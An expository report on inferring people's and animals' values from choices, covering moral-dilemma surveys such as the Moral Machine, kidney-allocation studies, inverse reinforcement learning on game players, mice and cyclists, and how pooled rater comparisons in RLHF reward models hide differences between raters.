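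People may also give because a norm requires it, even when nobody can reward them. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, some choosers could decide whether to find out how their options affected the recipient. Many chose not to, and took the option that paid them more. Choosers who knew the recipient's payoff from the start were more generous. Someone who cared only about the two payoffs would have no reason to avoid free information about one of them, so some of the generosity in ordinary dictator games probably comes from wanting to appear fair, to others or to oneself.

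### Animals and future people

The weight people give to a stranger's welfare is unusually easy to study in laboratory games, because a point is worth roughly the same to each player. With animals, an observer also has to estimate how much each option affects their welfare. Suppose a shopper pays €1 extra for eggs from outdoor hens. The shopper may care a lot about hens and think that living outdoors improves their lives a little, or care less and think that it improves their lives a lot. Only the product of the weight and the believed benefit affects the choice. Researchers who infer exchange rates between lives from the choices of language models face a similar ambiguity.

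When the beneficiaries are future people, it is uncertain whether they will exist and whether the help will reach them. A plan might give up one unit of welfare now for a gain of ten in a century. Someone who gives future people full weight but thinks the plan has a 10 per cent chance of working would value it the same as someone who is certain it will work but gives future people a tenth of the weight. An observer could tell these two people apart by measuring their beliefs about the chance of success, or by changing that chance by a known amount.

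Neither hens nor people born a century from now can return a favour, so direct reciprocity is a less likely explanation for concern about them than for generosity in a repeated game. A shopper who pays an extra euro for eggs from better-treated hens may still want to impress friends or think the eggs taste better. If the model has no term for the hens' welfare, the observer will have to attribute the extra euro to one of these motives, however many purchases the data include.

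## Surveys of moral dilemmas

In a survey of moral dilemmas, respondents choose between hypothetical outcomes for other people, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researcher can vary the features of the outcomes independently, so that old age, for example, does not always come with illness. This avoids the correlations that made drivers' weights hard to recover from a real road network. The researcher can also test additivity directly by changing one feature and holding the rest constant. However, respondents see only the features that the researcher lists, and their answers have no real consequences.

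The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website where people decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including pregnant women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. A group may be in the car or crossing the road, either with or against the signal. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The site has collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than 200 countries.

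### From characters to features

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) assumes that respondents value characters for their features. The model first describes each outcome with 24 counts, such as the number of old men saved or the number of people crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones converts these into 18 more abstract counts, such as the number of old people, female characters or doctors. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the 18 counts, and respondents choose between outcomes with softmax probabilities based on these values.

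Kim and colleagues wrote the table themselves, choosing the value dimensions and their groundings, so the answers determined only the weights. They suggest that a later model could learn the table from data. The table also restricts the weights, so being female has to add the same amount to the value of a doctor, an athlete and a child.

The model is hierarchical, like the one for learning other people's weights in the previous section. Its groups can be countries, for example, and it also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care about pregnant women too, an answer about infants changes the estimates of both weights.

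To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 who had each completed a session. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. The model became more accurate as the sample grew, and it outperformed both a model with the same weights for everyone and one that estimated each person's weights separately.

Eight answers cannot determine 18 weights, however. They give at most eight inequalities, and some features may never differ between the options in the eight dilemmas a person sees. The remaining information comes from the group's answers. If a Danish respondent has never faced a choice involving a doctor, the model infers how much that person values doctors from other Danes' answers and the respondent's own answers to other dilemmas. This estimate may predict well, but it is weak evidence about the individual.

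### Using a neural network to find missing terms

With millions of answers, researchers can also look for terms that a simple model lacks. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) trained a neural network to predict people's choices between two groups of pedestrians. The network can represent almost any pattern, so its accuracy is an estimate of how predictable the choices are. Where its predictions differ from a simple model's, the simple model is probably missing something.

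The simple model gave each character a weight, and added one penalty for making the car swerve and another for crossing illegally. It predicted poorly when a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in the car's path and the alternative was to swerve and hit a cat that was crossing legally. The two penalties outweighed the difference between the two characters' weights, so the model predicted that 41 per cent of people would save the woman. The network predicted 80 per cent, and the actual figure was 78 per cent. The researchers therefore added a term that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

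In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed this into a general method and applied it to 15.2 million answers. They argue that it is better to compare a simple model with the network than with the raw data, where the largest errors are often noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans, and the network predicted 17 per cent. With 649 independent answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone could not produce such a gap. A recording error or repeated answers from one source seem more likely. Either way, the network was useful because the anomaly had little effect on its prediction.

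They improved the simple model in four rounds. The table reports each model's AUC. Given one random case where the respondent saved the left side and one where the respondent did not, this is the probability that the model rates the left side as more likely to be saved in the first case. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
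| Character weights only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Both | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Both, plus six contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Plus further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The last row overstates accuracy because Agrawal and colleagues tested the model on the same answers they used to build it. Even so, all the added contrasts and combinations raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. A weighted sum therefore fits most answers, although it can be badly wrong about particular dilemmas, such as the one with the pregnant woman and the cat.

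For comparison, a standard statistical search, Bayesian variable selection, was run on 1,562 terms, including two- and three-way products of the original features. It repeatedly dropped terms whose weights might be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 terms were left, and the resulting model had an accuracy of 75.8 per cent and an AUC of 0.819, worse than the simple model after a single round of improvement. The search could not find the contrast between humans and animals because that contrast depends on all twenty characters at once, and no product of three features can express it.

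The search kept a separate weight for every character except the criminal and the cat, which allows a rough check on Kim and colleagues' table. The gap in weight between the female and male versions is 0.04 for doctors, 0.17 for ordinary adults and 0.25 for large people, whereas it would be constant if being female added the same amount to every character. Some of this variation may come from the other terms in the model, but it suggests that 18 features were too few.

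### Values that depend on the alternative

The contrast between humans and animals applies only when one side is human and the other is animal, so it depends on both outcomes, unlike the interaction terms earlier in the report, which depend on several scores of the same outcome. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so nearly all of the preference for humans comes from the contrast.

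Suppose we ignore swerving and signals. The main contrast term does not apply to a choice between two men and a man with a dog, so the model predicts an almost even split. It predicts the same for a man with a dog against two dogs. For two men against two dogs, the term does apply, and its weight of 1.03 raises the men's chances to about 74 per cent. Under softmax choice, no fixed values for the three groups could produce this pattern, because if two of the splits are even, the third must be even too.

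Respondents may sincerely hold a rule that humans come before animals, and apply it only when choosing between the two. Alternatively, they may infer from the contrast what the dilemma is about, and so pay less attention to the signal. Both explanations predict the same answers to these dilemmas.

### Three interactions tested in new experiments

Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for preregistered experiments testing three of their findings. The first was that people's preference for humans over animals is weaker when the human is a criminal. Participants saved a criminal rather than a dog 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the lane and the signal, compared with 79 to 91 per cent for other men. But an additive model with a low weight on criminals also predicts this difference. The evidence for an interaction comes from the original data, where a low weight did not fully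 explain the choices between criminals and animals.

The second finding, about children who cross illegally, is a better test of additivity. In the original data, when a boy crossing illegally was in the car's path and the alternative was to hit an old man crossing legally, 64 per cent of respondents saved the boy. When the same adult was added to both sides, only 52 per cent saved the boy's side. In an additive model with a single penalty for an illegal crossing, the two added adults would cancel out and the percentage would not change. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that respondents excuse children who break the law, but not a group that includes an adult.

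A penalty for each person who crosses illegally, as in the model of Kim and colleagues, would also explain the drop from 64 to 52 per cent. With that penalty, however, the extra adults should have raised the share who saved the boy's side from 88 to about 92 per cent when the old man was the one crossing illegally, but the share stayed at 88. An interaction therefore fits the original data better. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. A supplementary table gives the percentages in the opposite direction to the text, perhaps because its column headings were swapped.

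Third, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people give women, but not men, the benefit of the doubt when there is no signal and it is unclear who is breaking the law. Without a signal, participants spared a man in the car's path rather than a woman 14 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 25 per cent across the legal and illegal cases with a signal. They spared a woman in the car's path rather than a man 55 per cent of the time without a signal and an average of 50 per cent with one.

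An additive softmax model can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that crossing legally raises the log odds of being spared by 1.7 and crossing illegally lowers them by the same amount. A man with a 14 per cent chance of being spared when there is no signal then has a 47 per cent chance if he crosses legally and 3 per cent if he crosses illegally, an average of 25 per cent. If his chance without a signal were near 50 per cent, the two changes would nearly cancel out. All the predicted differences in this experiment involved people whom participants rarely spared, so the researchers should have compared log odds instead of percentages.

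### Pooled answers

These models combine answers from millions of people, so they can show an interaction that no individual has. Suppose half of the respondents care only about saving humans and the other half only about saving whoever is crossing legally. Each person follows their concern 98 per cent of the time when it favours one side, and picks at random when it doesn't. Respondents then save a human over an animal 74 per cent of the time if the signal doesn't favour either, and a legal crosser over an illegal one 74 per cent of the time if both are human. If these two effects added up in log odds, respondents would save a human crossing legally over an animal crossing illegally 89 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 98 per cent, because both halves favour the human. Distinguishing this from an interaction within individuals requires many answers from each person.

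Surveys on kidney allocation raise the same problem. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight fictional patients, who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and whether they had skin cancer in remission. In an earlier survey, 100 other people had suggested which characteristics should matter. The researchers pooled the comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which a patient with score p is chosen over one with score q with probability p/(p + q). This is softmax choice with each patient's value equal to the logarithm of their score. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) lists the scores.

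| Age | Rarely drank, no cancer | Often drank, no cancer | Rarely drank, cancer | Often drank, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| 70 | 0.070 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Frequent drinking divides the score by 9.7 for a healthy 30-year-old, 6.6 for a 30-year-old with cancer and about 5.8 for a healthy 70-year-old. If the three features were additive, it would divide every score by the same number. So a second disadvantage seems to matter less than the first, but differences between respondents could also explain the pattern.

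A kidney exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, so that the donors can swap recipients. When sets of transplants would help equally many patients, the researchers chose the set with the highest total score. Suppose one set contains the highest- and lowest-scoring patients in the table, and another contains the two 30-year-olds with a single disadvantage. Adding the scores favours the first set, with 1.003 against 0.339. Adding their logarithms favours the second, because 0.103 × 0.236 is more than 1.000 × 0.003. The survey results cannot show which method is right, because both rank individual patients in the same order and no respondent compared sets of patients.

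Freedman's later model keeps the three features additive for each person but lets the weights vary between people. Each time a patient and donor join a simulated exchange, the program draws a new set of weights from the estimated distribution and uses it to rank possible recipients for that donor. The recipients' average rank was typically 3.24 out of 8, compared with 3.66 when a single set of scores applied to everyone and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. The method largely guarantees this improvement, because it ranks recipients by the same weights it uses to choose them. The model has no interaction terms, so any departure from additivity can only appear as differences between people or as noise.

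### Asking the same questions again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected enough answers to study each person separately. They asked people to complete ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between kidney patients, and repeated six of the choices in every session. They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom had answered at least 300 questions.

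When one patient was clearly preferable, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. For the four repeated choices on which people disagreed most, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered each repeated choice the same way every time.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 74 per cent for models of different people. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule. Two models of the same simulated person agreed only about 88 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. The researchers take the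 gap between 80 and 88 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide.

The gap could also come from noise, because the simulated people never made mistakes. A person with fixed weights who makes softmax errors would produce less consistent models than they did. People in the larger study were least consistent when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals, as softmax choice with fixed weights predicts. A better benchmark would simulate people with fixed weights who make as many errors as the real participants.

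A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found some evidence of change over time in 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Among the 153 people whose answers and models were both least consistent, a model trained on one session predicted answers less accurately as more questions went by, in three of the four sessions tested. Fixed weights with a constant error rate would not produce this trend, but growing carelessness could. If carelessness were the cause, later sessions should also be harder to predict with models trained on answers from those same sessions.

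Other participants gradually relied more on the features that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what they really thought. A designer who wanted a system to follow a person's values would use the early answers if the person had tired and the late ones if the person had worked out their view, but could not tell from the choices alone which had happened.

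### Thresholds and context

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about how they make decisions on kidney allocation. Ten described using thresholds or other nonlinear ways of treating a patient's features. Four changed their minds during the interview, for instance about whether a patient's dependents should matter. When shown five possible decision strategies, many said adding up weights came closest to their own, but they could not give exact weights.

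Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models miss much of this, but the interviews describe several kinds of departure from linearity. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One explained that with one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". This is a nonlinear function of a single feature, so an additive model can still represent it. Two others said that dependents matter only if they or the patient are young, which is an interaction between features of the same patient.

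Another participant gave more weight to waiting time when the two patients were otherwise similar, and several ignored small differences between patients. Under these rules, how much a difference counts depends on which patients are being compared, which can lead to choices that no aggregation function can represent. For example, someone might give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, but if the waiting times differ by two years or less, choose the patient who would gain more years of life.

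| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 20 |

This person chooses B over A and C over B, because the differences in waiting time are small, but then chooses A over C. No set of scores can produce all three rankings. An observer who saw only some of these pairs could still fit an ordinary model and would not notice the cycle.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can represent thresholds and some interactions. It learns a curve for each feature, which may change with the value of one other feature, and adds up the results. They fitted it separately to each of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues.

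| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear weights) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Curves with interactions | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Under the new model, one participant appeared to value years of life gained only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78 per cent of that person's held-out choices, compared with 76 per cent for linear weights. Both figures varied by about four or five points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the two-point difference is not convincing evidence of an interaction.

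Similar accuracy does not prove that the values are linear either. One of the simulated people followed a rule with thresholds for dependents and waiting time. The new model recovered the thresholds, but its accuracy was only 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for linear weights. Most random pairs of patients do not test a threshold, so overall accuracy hardly depends on getting the thresholds right. Comparing a patient who has one dependent with an otherwise identical patient who has two would be a much better test.

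### Values, attention or the form of the question

An interaction in survey answers may reflect the respondent's values, what the respondent noticed, or how the researcher asked the question. Changing the survey format can help separate these explanations. If people rate patients one at a time, they can't apply a rule that depends on comparing patients, but the view that dependents matter only when young should still affect their ratings. Prompting people to consider every feature should weaken an interaction caused by inattention.

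Haste is probably not the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair of patients. Moral Machine respondents were also slower when Kim and colleagues' model predicted a nearly even split. Even when people answer slowly, they may simplify a difficult choice by ignoring some of the features. Boerstler and colleagues also varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left, so a habit of favouring one position could not create a preference for a particular patient.

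### From judgements to conduct

Respondents say what a car should do or who should receive a kidney, so they may be recommending a rule for others rather than predicting their own behaviour. Interviewees often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Boerstler and colleagues also note that their participants had nothing at stake, and that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

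The people in these dilemmas are strangers to the respondent, so the answers don't measure the effect of the relations that mattered in the previous section. Someone might rank fictional patients purely by need and still do everything possible to get a kidney for a sister. A survey also tells respondents the consequences of each choice, whereas many choosers in the dictator-game experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang avoided finding out how their choice affected the other player. A person's survey weights could therefore be accurate for the features shown and still predict little about what that person does when helping requires a sacrifice and the consequences are easy to ignore.

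## Records of play, travel and animal movement

Natural behaviour has real stakes, unlike survey answers. A thirsty mouse needs water, and a cyclist has to ride the chosen route. Records of such behaviour can also cover years of activity and a wide range of situations. But no experimenter has separated the factors that could affect each choice. Quick routes are often busy, and a mouse that has just drunk is always near the water. Several value structures can therefore explain the same record, and researchers have to choose between them partly by assumption.

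### Motives in World of Warcraft

Wang and colleagues studied World of Warcraft, an online game in which players develop a character by fighting, exploring and cooperating. Their data covered the movements of more than 70,000 players on one server over three years, and included details such as each character's level and whether it belonged to a guild, a lasting team of players.

The researchers took the value dimensions from a theory by Nick Yee rather than discovering them from the data, and wrote the reward functions themselves. Yee's theory groups ten motives under achievement, social contact and immersion. For each motive, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the reward a player could expect after each action by pursuing that motive alone. A linear program, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, then found the weights that gave the players' actual moves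 the largest advantage in expected reward over the best alternatives.

Players below level 50 gave more weight to advancement than those at higher levels. Warriors cared more about advancement and priests more about relationships, while guild members gave more weight to teamwork and relationships than players without a guild. Wang and colleagues note that these results agree with two earlier studies of the game, but they had used those studies to write the reward functions. If the relationship score depends on guild membership, the result for guild members partly follows from how the score was defined.

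The method predicted about 85 per cent of moves, compared with 49 to 59 per cent for three earlier IRL methods. A prediction counted as correct if the player made the move within five time steps. The error in the estimated values was 11.0 to 13.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 to 22.1 per cent for the earlier methods. However, this error is calculated by assuming that each method's own inferred weights are correct, so a low error is not evidence that they are.

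The separate value functions can also mislead. Suppose a player has time to gain either 10 units of advancement or 10 of relationship in one zone, or 6 of each in another. A player who weights the two equally gets a value of 5 from the first zone and 6 from the second, and so chooses the second. The method takes a weighted sum of what the player could get by pursuing each motive alone. With any weights that sum to 1, it values the first zone at 10 and the second at 6, so it can't explain the player's choice.

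Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights over time. The weights on advancement and competition rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion of the game raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Players may not have come to care more about advancement, since those at level 70 previously couldn't gain levels. The researchers describe refitting only the linear program for each period, so if the value functions stayed the same, a change in players' options would appear as a change in their preferences.

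### Goals that change as a mouse moves

Neuroscientists have applied IRL to the movements of two groups of ten mice that roamed freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had a total of 127 junctions and end points. One group had been deprived of water and could drink from a port at one end point. The other group was not thirsty and had no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the reward at node s and time t as

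rₜ(s) = α₁ₜu₁(s) + α₂ₜu₂(s) + ….

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every node a fixed reward, and each α is a weight that drifts smoothly over time. The mice make softmax choices based on these rewards. To choose the number of maps, the researchers fitted the model to 80 per cent of the trajectories and tested it on the rest.

Two reward maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map assigned reward to the water port and the other to home, the entrance to the labyrinth. A third map only repeated the water map. Water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other group had a home map and an "explore" map, which assigned reward to many nodes but not to home. For both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with fixed rewards.

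The names of the maps are partly a matter of interpretation. Ashwood and colleagues penalise large rewards and rapid changes in the weights, but rotating the maps into each other and adjusting the weights to match changes neither penalty. A water map and a home map therefore fit exactly as well as suitably scaled maps for "water plus home" and "water minus home". The same ambiguity affected the two drivers' values.

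The smooth change in the weights may not describe any individual mouse either. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar trajectories per group, each about 20 steps long, and fitted one time course to each group's trajectories. If each mouse switched abruptly from valuing water to valuing home, but at a different moment, the pooled weights would still change gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits the same trajectories with abrupt switches between two intentions, labelled "thirsty" and "tired" for one group and "exploring" and "tired" for the other.

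*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer records of the thirsty mice, with 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. Its model, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching modes depends on the mouse's current mode and location, and the reward can depend on both its current and previous locations.

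A model with three modes, named water, home and explore, fitted better than models with two, four or five. Predictions on held-out trajectories improved when switches between modes could depend on location, and when rewards could depend on the previous location. Remembering three or four locations improved them further, so it remains unclear how much history matters.

In explore mode, a mouse at the water port had an inferred reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This probably reflects the apparatus, which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Even a mouse that always wanted water would have reason to leave an empty port, so an observer who did not know about the limit could wrongly infer that the mouse liked moving.

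### Dopamine as an outside check

Inferred rewards are easier to trust if they match evidence beyond the behaviour used to infer them. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. They divided the behaviour into nine types, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated the current type as the state and the next type as the action. They chose a model with five modes. Making the reward depend on earlier states worsened predictions, unlike in the labyrinth.

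The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine ranged from 0.04 in one mode to 0.48 in another. Even at 0.48, inferred reward accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in dopamine. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for the same arena data, using a method that infers a distribution of rewards.

These correlations are some evidence that the inferred numbers track a real signal, but they don't show that the mice had five separate goals. A softmax model that assigns a reward to every pair of current and next behaviours can reproduce any set of transition frequencies. A reward map may therefore be little more than a record of which behaviours usually follow which.

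### Switching goals, interacting values or thirst

Suppose a mouse keeps alternating between visiting the water port and going home to rest. At least three value structures would produce this record.

With switching goals, only water is rewarding in one mode and only home in the other, and reaching either place triggers a switch.

With interacting values, the mouse always makes the choice that gives the larger product of its total water and total rest so far. Suppose it has had 1 unit of water and 2 of rest, and each visit adds 2 units. Drinking would raise the product to 6 and resting would raise it to 4, so the mouse drinks. With 3 units of water and 2 of rest, drinking would give a product of 10 and resting 12, so it rests, and the alternation continues. As in earlier examples, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts would give the same choices.

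The reward for a drink depends on how thirsty the mouse is, while rest always has the same moderate reward. Drinking removes the thirst, which builds up again as the mouse rests.

An observer who records only the mouse's location sees the same trajectory in all three cases. A fixed reward for each location fits poorly, because the mouse sometimes goes to the port and sometimes goes home from the same junction. Models with changing rewards fit better, but a single fixed reward function could too if the state included thirst or the running totals. In SWIRL, location partly stands in for thirst. Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again.

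To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could give the resting mouse 2 units of water through a tube just before it would have left for the port, or use warm, dry air to make it thirstier without changing how much it has drunk or rested.

| Explanation | After water through the tube | In warm, dry air |
|---|---|---|
| Switching goals, triggered by location | Still goes to the port | No change |
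| Product of water and rest | Stays at home | No change |
| Thirst | Stays at home | Goes to the port sooner |

If thirst itself triggered the switches, the switching model would make the same predictions as the thirst model. The labyrinth data contain no interventions that would test whether it did. The two groups of mice differed both in thirst and in whether there was water to find, so the lack of a water map for the second group does not show that those mice cared less about water.

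### Routes taken by e-bike riders

Travel records allow similar estimates for people. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (Qian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) started with 89,259 trips on shared electric bikes in 2023 and fitted its main model to 9,686 choices. For each trip, the options were the routes that riders had taken between the same two places, plus the shortest path on the map. The model gives each route a weighted sum and applies a softmax to those sums, with a correction for routes that overlap.

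Riders preferred protected bike lanes and avoided turns, crossings and slopes steeper than 10 per cent. They valued moving a tenth of a route from a major road without a bike lane to one with a protected lane about as much as avoiding one and a half turns.

The weight on distance is harder to believe. Each turn has a weight of −0.28 and each unit of length −0.48, which implies that a rider would add about 40 per cent to a trip of average length to avoid one turn. The choice of alternatives may explain this. The computed shortest paths averaged 14.8 turns, compared with 9.8 for the real routes, and were almost always entered in the model as rejected options. Any feature that distinguishes a computed path from a real one, including a short length or many turns, will therefore look like something riders dislike. When road types were left out of the model, the weight on length was +0.64, which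 would mean that riders preferred longer routes.

Qian and colleagues also found that bike lanes on major roads mattered more on longer trips, and suggest that comfort becomes more important as a ride gets longer. However, they measured lanes as a share of the route, and a given share covers twice as many kilometres on a route twice as long. A rider who dislikes every kilometre without a lane equally, however long the trip, would therefore show the same pattern. Different people may also make the longer trips, which can't be checked because the data identify bikes rather than riders.

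Qian and colleagues caution that their results are associations, partly because cities do not place bike lanes at random. A lane may attract riders to a street, or planners may have put it on a street that riders already liked.

### Wrong actions, missing information and unseen plans

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways an observer with the wrong model of an agent can misread its values. These are practical versions of the problems behind the misspecification theorems.

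An observer can misjudge which actions were available to an agent. If the observer thinks the agent could have done something that was impossible, the agent will seem to have chosen not to do it. The observer can also misjudge what the agent knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the observer assumes they knew it was closed, they may seem to have wanted a walk.

Long-term plans make values harder to infer when the record is short or the model of planning is slightly wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error in how the plan works could predict fewer days correctly, so choosing the model that predicts best could lead to the wrong values.

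Steinhardt and Evans also simulated inference about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal planning with softmax errors assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, the model explained all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

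The studies of natural behaviour address these problems unevenly.

| Study | Available actions | What the agent knew | Long-term plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, game players | Compares only feasible moves | Not modelled | Up to three years of play, but nothing outside the game |
| Ashwood and colleagues, mice | Known: at most four at each node | Leaves out early trips, when mice were learning the labyrinth | Trajectories of about 20 steps |
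| Ke and colleagues, mice | Known, as above | Assumes that mice had learned the labyrinth | Trajectories of 500 steps |
| Qian and colleagues, e-bike riders | Guessed from other riders' routes and the shortest path | Not modelled | Single trips by unidentified riders |

The labyrinth comes closest to meeting the requirements, because its walls determine which moves are possible. Even there, Ke and colleagues suggest that longer memories may improve the fit because a mouse does not know the whole labyrinth. That explanation is in some tension with their assumption that the mouse acts optimally.

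For travellers, the three errors are hard to separate. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, consider a traveller who appears to avoid a toll road. The traveller may dislike the price, have to drop a child at school, lack a vehicle, not know about the road or be avoiding traffic, or the GPS record may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the behaviour whichever of the six explanations is true. Tran, Bui and Mai recommend representing known prohibitions as limits on the available actions rather than as large penalties in the reward.

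### Learning from changes in what is available

Even a perfect record of actions and beliefs contains no evidence about a tradeoff that never arose. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits weights to recordings of people who were almost always at cruising speed. The data therefore could not determine how heavily to penalize standing still, although a planner that starts from rest needs this weight.

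Changes that researchers did not arrange can supply some of the missing variation. Suppose a toll road saves ten minutes and costs €2, and 60 per cent of drivers take it. When the toll rises to €3, the share falls to 48 per cent. If a is the weight on a minute saved and b is the weight on a euro spent, the log odds of taking the road give 10a − 2b = 0.41 before the rise and 10a − 3b = −0.08 after it. The value of time, a/b, is therefore about €0.28 a minute, or €17 an hour.

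This calculation assumes that drivers know about the new price and that nothing else has changed. If the toll road becomes less crowded and saves eleven minutes, the same shares imply that drivers value their time at about €16 an hour. The calculation also assumes that time is the road's only attraction. If drivers like its smooth surface too, the price change still reveals b, but separating the value of the surface from the value of the time saved requires one of them to change, for example because roadworks slow the toll road. Tran and colleagues find that studies of learned travel behaviour provide little evidence about how people respond to actual interventions of this kind.

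## Human ratings of text and hidden differences between raters

Travel records contain only the tradeoffs that travellers happened to face. Chatbot developers have more control because they decide which options people compare. A rater reads a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. But an answer is much harder than a route to describe with a few features, and developers usually pool the choices of many raters.

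Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer gives each answer a score. They assume that raters follow softmax choice, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The scores represent the raters' preferences, which may differ from those the chatbot's own choices reveal.

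### What pooling hides

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Suppose half of all raters value the formal answer 2 units more than the casual one, and the other half value it 2 units less. The first group picks the formal answer 88 per cent of the time and the second group 12 per cent, so the formal answer wins half of all comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices without rater identities gives both answers the same score, as it would if no rater cared about formality.

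In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They prove that a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

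In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its users rate information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant instead of something else, while the rest gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 units more than the alternative on average, but if users make no mistakes, 80 per cent of them prefer the alternative, so the reward model ranks the information lower.

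A better algorithm could not correct this with the same data. If low-income users gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, yet every user would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons do not always reveal which answer is worth more on average. If users make softmax errors, their choices depend on the size of the gain, but only slightly in this example. They would choose the information in 41.5 per cent of comparisons if low-income users gained 10 units and in 40.6 per cent if they gained 3, although its average value is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

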